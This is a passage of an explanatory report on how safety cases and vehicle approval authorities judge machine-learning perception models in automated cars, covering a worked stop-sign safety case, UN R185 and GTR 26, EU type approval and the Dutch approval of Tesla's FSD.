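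Browning (2026) reports in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* that TÜV SÜD has also certified a driverless tractor for ports and logistics yards under the EU's Machinery Regulation, including its AI-based perception and collision avoidance. This shows that a certifier is willing to judge a product whose safety depends on a trained model. But a yard is a much more limited environment than a public road, and the certificate does not apply to cars.

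### A short review of the stop-sign case

The table applies the patterns to York's published case. The codes are those of the AMLAS diagrams.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Objection | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety requirements are right (A1.1) | Limits of 95%, 1% and 1.2 m | No published risk calculation and no limit per encounter | The calculation, and a limit on missed signs |
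| The machine-learning requirements preserve them (G2.3) | mAP of at least 0.90 | A detector can reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs | Separate limits at the car's confidence threshold |
| The data are sufficient (G3.1) | 52,000 German images, some with synthetic weather | Most signs stand on the wrong side of the road, and many combinations are missing | UK recordings from the car, and a reasoned list of gaps |
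| The model type is appropriate (G4.5) | Other projects use YOLO for driving | The precedent includes no miss rates | A comparison of model classes on York's own task |
| The parameters are appropriate (G4.6) | Starting weights from a truck | The detector may have inherited weaknesses | Misses by condition, compared with versions trained from random weights |
| The process is appropriate (G4.7) | A log of choices and improvements | The number of rejected candidates is unknown | The complete log |
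| The model passed internal tests (G4.2) | Several candidates meet the limits | The best of many scores is too high | Every candidate's score, and the number of different signs |
| Verification was independent (G5.2) | People outside the team create the data | Some images are altered copies of existing ones | Access records, and a check that no original is in the development data |
| The test data are sufficient (G5.9) | Extreme conditions and hard cases chosen by experts | No count of signs and no real fog | Enough separate approaches per condition, some in real fog |
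| The results meet the requirement (G5.5) | A curve that stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 | The curve is only an illustration | Measured results, with visibility in metres |
| The test platform is representative (G5.6) | A plan to retest on the car's computer | No results for the converted detector | Results for the exact file the car will run |

York wrote this case to explain a method. If a manufacturer submitted it for a real car, the assessor would have to reject it. She should start with the first two rows, because new requirements would change the pass marks for all the later tests, and any tests already run might have to be repeated.

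Some objections would take much longer to answer than others. In a real project the full log, the access records and the candidates' scores should already exist, so the team could answer the objections that call for them within days. Collecting UK recordings and approaches in real fog could take months. The team can reduce that work by making a smaller claim. Hawkins suggests renegotiating the requirements if verification goes badly, for instance so that the car only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

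### Do safety cases hide faults?

A team that has to argue that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. Her hazard-analysis method, STPA, starts from control actions that could cause harm, such as braking too late. STPA can be used alongside a safety argument, and an annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of it.

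*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that teams sometimes use GSN to document decisions they have already made. By then, finding a serious fault would delay the release, so the team has a strong reason not to look for one. The paper also notes that GSN offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good.

The standard warning is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had already prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the fire. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. York's argument that YOLO has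 worked in other vehicles uses similar reasoning.

A team can respond to the criticism by putting the counter-arguments into the safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call these defeaters in their Assurance 2.0 framework. The team has to refute each one with evidence or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. For York's claim about YOLO, a defeater could be that the earlier vehicles never drove in thick fog. The team could answer with fog results from its own detector, or record that fog remains a risk and restrict the ODD.

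Assurance 2.0 also limits each step of an argument to one of five types: making a claim more specific, replacing it with another, splitting it up, calculating, or bringing in evidence. Chen and colleagues explain that side claims help justify these steps. York replaces "detects the sign in 95% of frames" with "has an mAP of at least 0.90". The side claim for this step would have to be that every detector with an mAP of 0.90 detects at least 95% of signs, which is plainly false. GSN also has a place for this justification, but Assurance 2.0 makes the gap between the two claims harder to overlook.

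Defeaters do not remove confirmation bias if the safety case's writers choose them, because the writers can pick objections they already know how to answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this bias and the practical handling of defeaters remain problems. They propose templates that cover requirements, testing and operation under six headings taken from factory quality control, such as people, methods and measurement. The templates should help a team notice a missing topic, but they don't check the quality of the evidence under each heading. Chen and colleagues also plan to generate the diagrams automatically, which could speed up the writing of safety cases but not their review.

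A stronger remedy is to have someone else write the defeaters. Before reading the team's argument, the assessor could examine the model, the data and the test results and list the ways the car could hit someone. She also needs time, access and a manager who doesn't lose money if the release slips. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to read BAE's reports or otherwise check BAE's work.

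UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which test the argument after release. Each one links a claim to a measurement and a threshold. For example, York's car could record every mapped stop sign that never appeared in its object database. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses at most one sign in 2,000, and 1,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day. Together they pass about 18,000 signs in 30 days, so a detector exactly at the limit would miss about nine. If misses are independent, that detector would miss 18 or more less than 1% of the time, so a count that high would give the manufacturer good reason to doubt the claim before anyone had crashed. People have to check the recorded misses, because some would be errors in the map.

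Monitoring can also uncover hazards that the argument's authors never considered. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Clinicians using it found that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis. For a car, a similar discovery could come only after someone has been harmed, so indicators can't replace the review before release.

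### How many flaws reviewers find

Few studies have measured how many flaws assessors catch. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in them. This shows that flaws get past review, but not how many the original reviewers had caught.

Both published worked examples also contain errors that a careful reader can find, such as the wrong five-frame limit in SMIRK's results and Hawkins's wording of SR2. In the diagrams by Paterson and colleagues, the code G2.2 refers to two different claims. In a large safety case, this could lead someone to attach evidence to the wrong claim. These errors are weak evidence about trained assessors, because publication is not a safety assessment.

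A company could test its own assessors by planting flaws in a copy of a safety case, such as an altered limit or results from the wrong model file. If the assessors find 14 of 20 flaws, the company has a rough estimate of their detection rate, at least for the kinds of flaws it planted.

Two assessors who work separately, as in SMIRK's inspection, can also estimate the number of real flaws by comparing their lists. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the two assessors' chances of finding a flaw are independent. If both trust mAP as a measure of safety, neither will list the argument's reliance on it as a flaw, and the estimate will be too low.

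## What approval authorities require before deployment

In the EU, the UK, Japan and China, a public body called the approval authority must approve a vehicle type before cars of that type can be sold, even if an assessor has already given a favourable report. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

An authority can learn about a perception model by examining evidence on the model itself, such as its miss rate on verification data, or by watching how the car behaves. Watching the car reveals little about rare misses. If a car stops at all 300 stop signs in a test, the result rules out only failure rates above 1%, while the invented budget for York's detector allowed one missed sign in 2,000. The authority therefore depends heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence, and approval regimes differ in how much of it the authority asks to see.

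### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum (WP.29) approved two regulations for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD). UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) sets out the same approach under a separate treaty that also includes the United States.

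The system has to drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists manufacturers' main duties. They need an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for keeping the product safe from design to retirement. They must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, they have to monitor the vehicles and report on their performance.

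Manufacturers have to write a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case under R185, while a designated assessor may review it under GTR 26. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 in March that both sets of draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer therefore proposes an acceptable miss rate for its perception model, and the authority judges whether that rate is reasonable. An authority that lacks machine-learning expertise could easily mistake an mAP of 0.90 for evidence that a car detects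 enough stop signs.

R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, R185 will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. That is later than UN News expected, which was about a month after the June vote. R185 will not bind a country on that date if the country has objected or given notice that it won't apply the regulation from then.

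GTR 26 works differently. A global technical regulation formally exists once WP.29 votes for it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Each member then starts its own process for putting some or all of it into national law. A member that finds it cannot do so can notify WP.29.

Members of the R185 treaty recognise each other's approvals, so a weak review in one country could let an unsafe detector onto roads in many others. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on authorities' competence would also apply to countries that receive vehicles already approved elsewhere. The UK's representative replied that they apply only to the authority granting the approval.

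### Where the model appears in the evidence

Under the UN rules, an authority learns about a perception model mainly through the safety case. If a manufacturer claims that its car stops for pedestrians at night, the authority can ask for the evidence, including the detector's results at night. How closely it examines the training data will depend partly on guidance that is still in draft.

The guidance presents explanations and examples alongside the text of the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists the topics covered, including the ODD, driving in normal and critical situations, safety management, simulation credibility, safety cases and confirmatory testing by authorities. The list does not include training data or the choice of model, although a discussion of safety cases could cover both. WP.29 received a revised version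 in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

A late amendment to GTR 26, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and identify its limitations. For tests on artificial fog, York would have to state, for example, that its haze formula fades near and distant objects equally. The authority could then ask for results in real fog.

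According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a September paper, the UK found that some R185 requirements have no specific provision for how authorities should assess them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UK asks whether to align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it. Until WP.29 decides, a manufacturer could face different checks on the same requirement in different countries.

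Another UK paper considers approving a driving system separately from the car. This would suit suppliers that sell the same perception and driving software to several carmakers, because authorities would not have to repeat the whole assessment for each vehicle. But a detector's results depend on the camera, its position and the car's computer. The paper acknowledges that the requirements would be hard to divide between the system and the car. It suggests that the supplier and carmaker share safety-management duties and that the system be validated in each vehicle. It also warns that the supplier and carmaker might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

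For monitoring after release, the European Commission has tested whether simple traffic measurements can reveal danger before a crash. In a US driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. An authority could use either measurement to identify a car that follows too closely, but neither would show whether the detector or the planning software caused the problem.

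A new workshop on applying R185 and GTR 26 first met on 15 October 2026, and it can propose amendments. Its secretariat comes from the carmakers' association OICA and the TÜV Association, whose members test and certify products. Both associations have practical experience of approvals, but they also have members with a commercial interest in how authorities interpret the rules.

### The UN group on artificial intelligence

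In March 2025, the UK and Germany proposed a separate UN group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they argued that authorities and their technical services (the outside bodies that carry out tests for them) had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. They also argued that general AI laws might not suit vehicles.

The group's draft reference document went to WP.29 in June 2026. It describes how manufacturers use AI, what can go wrong and how they might manage the risks, with examples from standards such as ISO 21448. It is not a regulation. WP.29 gave the group another year, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group plans to submit a formal version for WP.29's June 2027 session. The chairs have offered to help rewrite the draft, partly to fix problems with its structure.

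The risk catalogue that feeds into the document is more useful to someone judging a detector. Its April 2026 version, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists 23 risks across five stages: specification, model and training, data, verification, and use on the road. It cites relevant parts of ISO/PAS 8800, the EU's AI Act and other frameworks for each risk.

York's example includes several of these risks. One is "distribution shift", a difference between the training data and the conditions of use, such as training on German images for a car used on UK roads. Another is "insufficient test coverage", because the model was not tested in real fog. An authority could ask the manufacturer about each risk, but the catalogue does not specify which answers are good enough.

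The UK proposed adding six organisational risks, which concern governance, the supply chain, unclear roles and competences, safety processes that deteriorate over time, poor control of changes to AI components, and a lack of independence between development and verification. The June draft has seven risks that affect the whole system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them, poor governance and process drift, are close to UK proposals.

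Independence of testing merits a separate entry because the requirement is easy to meet on paper. SMIRK's testers worked for a separate company but used the same simulator as the developers. An authority should ask which company employed the testers, who controlled access to the verification data, and how those data differ from the training data.

### What the industry wants

In April, OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, submitted their own version of the risk catalogue, which lists 14 risks. It keeps the same five stages and also refers to ISO/PAS 8800. In June, they asked the group to shorten the draft reference document, merge the risks for the whole life cycle with the organisational ones, and add the safety benefits of AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises these comments.

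One request is to delete the paragraph on "systematic performance disparities" and keep the paragraph before it. An overall miss rate can hide a large gap between children and adults, as with the detectors Li and colleagues tested. A separate paragraph would make an authority more likely to ask for results by age, though deleting it may be harmless if the earlier paragraph already covers the subject.

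In December 2025, while WP.29 was still drafting the GTR on automated driving, the industry bodies also submitted a document entitled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence", which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). They evidently found the draft's statement on AI unclear. In March, OICA praised the rules for bridging two certification regimes and called for further harmonisation. A single set of evidence would save manufacturers from preparing a different safety case for each market.

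### The Dutch proposal to audit how companies develop AI

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers adopt an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. An authority would audit how a company collects data, develops and verifies models, controls changes and monitors models in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal is meant to avoid both AI tests for individual products and new approvals for model updates.

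Audits are useful because there is no agreed test for a pedestrian detector that works for every camera and every operational design domain (ODD), and because a manufacturer may retrain its model several times a year. An audit can also uncover problems that testing the finished model might miss, such as discarded test results or verification images that developers had already seen. Finding such problems would give authorities a reason to examine every manufacturer's training data.

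Good procedures don't guarantee a good detector, so auditing them has the same weakness as a process certificate. An audit might not have caught the wrong five-frame limit in SMIRK's results, for example, because the team had a requirement, a test and a written result.

Dropping new approvals for model updates is the riskier half of the proposal. It would be easier to defend if the audited procedure included fixed release limits, such as a cap on newly missed pedestrians in each slice of the test data, and if the authority received the results of every update. The authority could then allow most updates without a new approval and still stop one that made the car worse at detecting children.

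### Driver assistance and EU type approval

UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed. The driver remains responsible and must watch the road throughout. The text on EUR-Lex includes specifications for physical tests, principles for judging whether simulations are credible, and a form on which the manufacturer declares what the system can do. An authority can compare that declaration with the car's behaviour on a track, but track tests do not measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian whom the driver then avoids.

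R171 also sets specific limits on what a system may do, which are hard to apply to end-to-end models. Writing from the viewpoint of RDW, the Dutch approval authority, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain in *ADAS L2 developments* that regulators sometimes cannot practically hold such a model to a fixed limit, and that its tests are harder to repeat.

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation offers another route to approval for systems that conflict with existing rules. The manufacturer has to explain why they conflict and show, with test results, that its technology is at least as safe as those rules require. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, then defines the necessary exemptions, examines the data, studies and test reports for each, and checks the evidence in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. It also audits the company's safety management.

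In 2022, the EU adopted a separate act for fully automated systems. The version on EUR-Lex covers safety management, the traffic scenarios a manufacturer has to consider, the assessment of its safety concept and validation results, and the data it reports from vehicles in use. Authorities can rely on technical services for much of this work. In August 2026, RDW (2026) published its requirements for organisations that want to carry out assessments under the act.

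The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, can class a vehicle's AI safety component as high-risk, but it exempts products under the type-approval regulation from most of its direct obligations. Under that version, a carmaker doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment for its pedestrian detector. Instead, when the European Commission writes new vehicle rules, it has to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include risk management, suitable training data, documentation and human oversight. The requirements on training data bind carmakers only once the Commission puts them into the vehicle rules.

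### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026, RDW became the first European authority to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system built around an end-to-end neural network. RDW granted the approval under Article 39, so it initially applied only in the Netherlands. The case shows that an authority can test a system extensively while the public may see little of the evidence about its model.

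Tesla published part of its argument in *Article 39*. The company requested five exemptions from R171. Two let the system start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking the driver to hold the wheel, one for highways and one for other roads. The other three let it start manoeuvres regardless of what the driver monitoring detects, corner harder than R171 permits, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match other traffic.

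The most prominent evidence is a comparison of crashes in North America. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on road type, with the system on than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. However, Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not account for weather, time of day, traffic density or driving difficulty. Drivers may choose to switch the system on when driving is easy.

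An invented example shows how much driving conditions could affect the comparison. Suppose the system and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per million kilometres in dry daylight and four in rain or darkness. If 95% of the system's distance is in dry daylight, it averages 1.15 crashes per million kilometres. If only 70% of the distance driven manually is in dry daylight, human drivers average 1.9. The system would appear 39% safer without preventing a single crash. The comparison therefore can't rule out easier driving as the explanation for Tesla's result, though this example doesn't show that it is the explanation.

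When RDW approved the system, it stated that the US and European versions are not comparable. A crash rate for one version, such as the North American figures, is therefore weak evidence about the other, even if drivers used both in the same conditions.

Tesla's European evidence is closer to the product RDW approved. Its engineering fleet drove over 793,000 miles (1.28 million km) in eight countries with no collision that Tesla attributed to the system. If collisions are independent, this rules out rates above about one per 425,000 km. But the fleet's drivers may supervise the system more carefully than ordinary owners, so the result may not apply to them.

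Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities and reports no safety-critical events. The pass rate was 99.7% at pedestrian crossings and 98.9% in 6,974 roundabout tests, so about 77 roundabout tests did not pass. Because the cars repeated the same routes, the results are not independent, and they could be too favourable if the training data included those routes.

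Tesla's summary of this evidence covers collisions, emergency braking, steering and driver attention, but gives no miss rate for pedestrians. A team could measure how often the car fails to slow down for a pedestrian in its path, even with an end-to-end network, and report separate results for children, darkness and rain. Tesla describes its training data as an extensive collection of driving scenarios and shows a video of sample clips. An assessor using AMLAS would need to know what the collection contains and lacks.

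Tesla argues that the system should not be judged only by how it performs manoeuvres, because driver monitoring and driver education also contribute to its safety. That is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, but it means that a low collision rate could result from drivers correcting the network's errors. The collision rate therefore cannot be used to measure the network's perception.

In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW describes more than 3,000 hours of testing Tesla's system over more than 18 months, with over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own data experts review the statistics. It compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that lacked it. If engineers drove the test cars and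 ordinary owners drove the others, the comparison reflected differences between drivers as well as between systems.

RDW's public conclusion rests largely on driver monitoring. In April it wrote that strict monitoring makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was describing the system as "at least as safe as" the others. RDW published no detection rates, and says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. It may have seen much more evidence about the network than it can publish, but outsiders can't check that evidence.

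By the June statement, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". RDW does not define a relevant incident. If the phrase covers every serious crash, and crashes are independent, the record rules out a serious crash rate above one per 8 million km. Germany has about one traffic death per 250 million km, so 24 million km is far too short a distance to show whether the system prevents deaths. RDW now requires monthly rather than yearly reports, which should help it notice a problem sooner.

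### Objections to the approval

Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) put nine questions to RDW in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asked for the evidence that the system improves safety beyond what compulsory features such as emergency braking achieve. It also asked whether RDW had specifically tested the system at night, whether tests had taken place in other member states, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would grow to trust the system too much over weeks or months.

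In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The Dutch transport minister, Vincent Karremans, denied that RDW had based its approval on those statistics (Sterling, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*) and refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW's account of its own tests supports his denial, but without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether RDW would have granted the approval if Tesla had not supplied its statistics.

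Other countries do not have to accept the Dutch decision yet. By mid-June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had given preliminary approval. Finland's transport agency was assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions (Traficom, 2026), which is sensible because the system relies on cameras and may have to drive in snow. EU member states may vote on approval for the whole bloc on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

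In November, RDW approved a change Tesla had requested. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that FSD may now exceed speed limits by at most 10%, down from 50%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, its top speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. With a half-second delay and hard braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance drops from 41 m to 24 m. The car can therefore be 17 m closer to a pedestrian when the system recognises them and still stop in time, even with no change to the network. An authority that cannot examine a model closely can still reduce the harm from its errors by limiting what the car may do.

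### The United Kingdom, China and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a careful and competent human driver as the benchmark for self-driving cars, as York does for its stop-sign detector. Ministers authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The benchmark applies to the car's driving, so a manufacturer still has to work out what miss rate is acceptable for its detector.

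China has made its rules for automated driving compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the national standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July, covers cars, buses and lorries at automation levels 3 and 4. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

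Approval requirements also cover what the car does when it can't continue. If a level 3 system asks the driver to take over and nobody responds, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane. In either case, it must switch on its hazard lights. A tester can check all this by watching the car, without inspecting the model. But the manoeuvre helps only if the system detects that it can't continue safely, and a detector that misses a pedestrian while reporting high confidence may give no warning.

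In the United States, no authority examines a perception model before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. ETSC's letter mentions an NHTSA investigation into Tesla's system. The agency is concerned that the system may not detect when glare or something else impairs its cameras, or may not warn the driver properly. A pre-sale test could have checked for this weakness by pointing the cameras at a low sun or a bright lamp, but under self-certification the manufacturer decides whether to run one.

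NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving, last issued in 2017. It will publish drafts chapter by chapter, followed by a consolidated version, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The comment period opened on 31 July 2026 and runs for a year. The 15 proposed topics include safety cases, safety management, and verification with advanced testing methods. None of their titles mentions training data or machine learning, though both would fit in the chapter on verification. The new guidance would also be voluntary unless NHTSA turned it into a rule.

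### When a retrained model needs a new approval

A UN paper on AI states that regulated safety systems do not learn while customers are driving. Retraining a model creates a new version. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper, the new version must be validated, verified and assessed again, followed by a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156 (R156).

R156 requires manufacturers to hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, for their software-update process. The manufacturer has to determine whether each update affects a function that an authority has approved. If the update changes the approved function or its documented performance, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record of its reasoning. The manufacturer therefore makes the first decision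 about whether the authority sees a retrained model.

If York's team corrected a spelling mistake on the car's display, the approved function would stay the same. If it retrained the detector so the car could also drive at night, the ODD would change and the authority would have to examine the new conditions. A detector retrained on extra images of fog, with the same ODD and a slightly better average score, is harder to classify.

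WP.29's 2024 guidance says AI updates should not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). That wording leaves open what counts as significant. If a retrained detector has a better average score but misses people whom the old version detected, a manufacturer that looks only at the average might conclude in good faith that it need not consult the authority.

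A manufacturer and authority could agree on a better test at the first approval. Any update that changes the weights would count as affecting the approved function, and the manufacturer would submit an encounter-by-encounter comparison of the old and new versions. The authority would reassess the car if new misses exceeded an agreed limit in any slice. This would take more work than checking the average, but the manufacturer should already have the results from its own release tests.

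For systems approved under Article 39, Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe an additional assessment of how each software update affects the exemptions, with continued contact between RDW and the manufacturer. An update that leaves crash rates unchanged could still, for example, make the car corner harder or drive faster than the exemption allows.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to R156 on software identification and update provisions, and to R171 on continued compliance. Identification matters for trained models because two sets of weights can have the same size, file name and software libraries but detect different pedestrians. A record of the exact weights lets an authority check that a car on the road contains the approved model.

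### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What the authority sees about the model | What it judges through the car's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185, automated driving | Due to take effect at the end of January 2027 unless over a fifth of members object | Evidence in the safety case, and an audit of safety management | Track and road tests, then incident reports |
| GTR 26, automated driving | Established; each country decides how to put it into law | Much the same as R185, sometimes through a designated assessor | Much the same as R185 |
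| UN R171, driver assistance | In force | The manufacturer's declaration of what the system can do, and evidence that simulations are credible | Physical tests, with a driver responsible |
| EU act on automated driving | In force since 2022 | The safety concept, validation results and safety management | Performance in traffic scenarios, then data from use |
| EU Article 39, new technology | In use; a vote on Tesla's system may come on 15 December | Data, studies and test reports for each exemption, partly confidential | Track and road tests, then monthly reports in Tesla's case |
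| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024 | Evidence that supports the application | Whether the car drives safely and legally |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Compulsory for new types from July 2027 | Probably similar to GTR 26, whose draft China used | Detailed manoeuvres, such as stopping safely when nobody takes over |
| United States | Self-certification; voluntary guidance under revision | Nothing before sale, unless the manufacturer volunteers it | Defects and crashes after sale |
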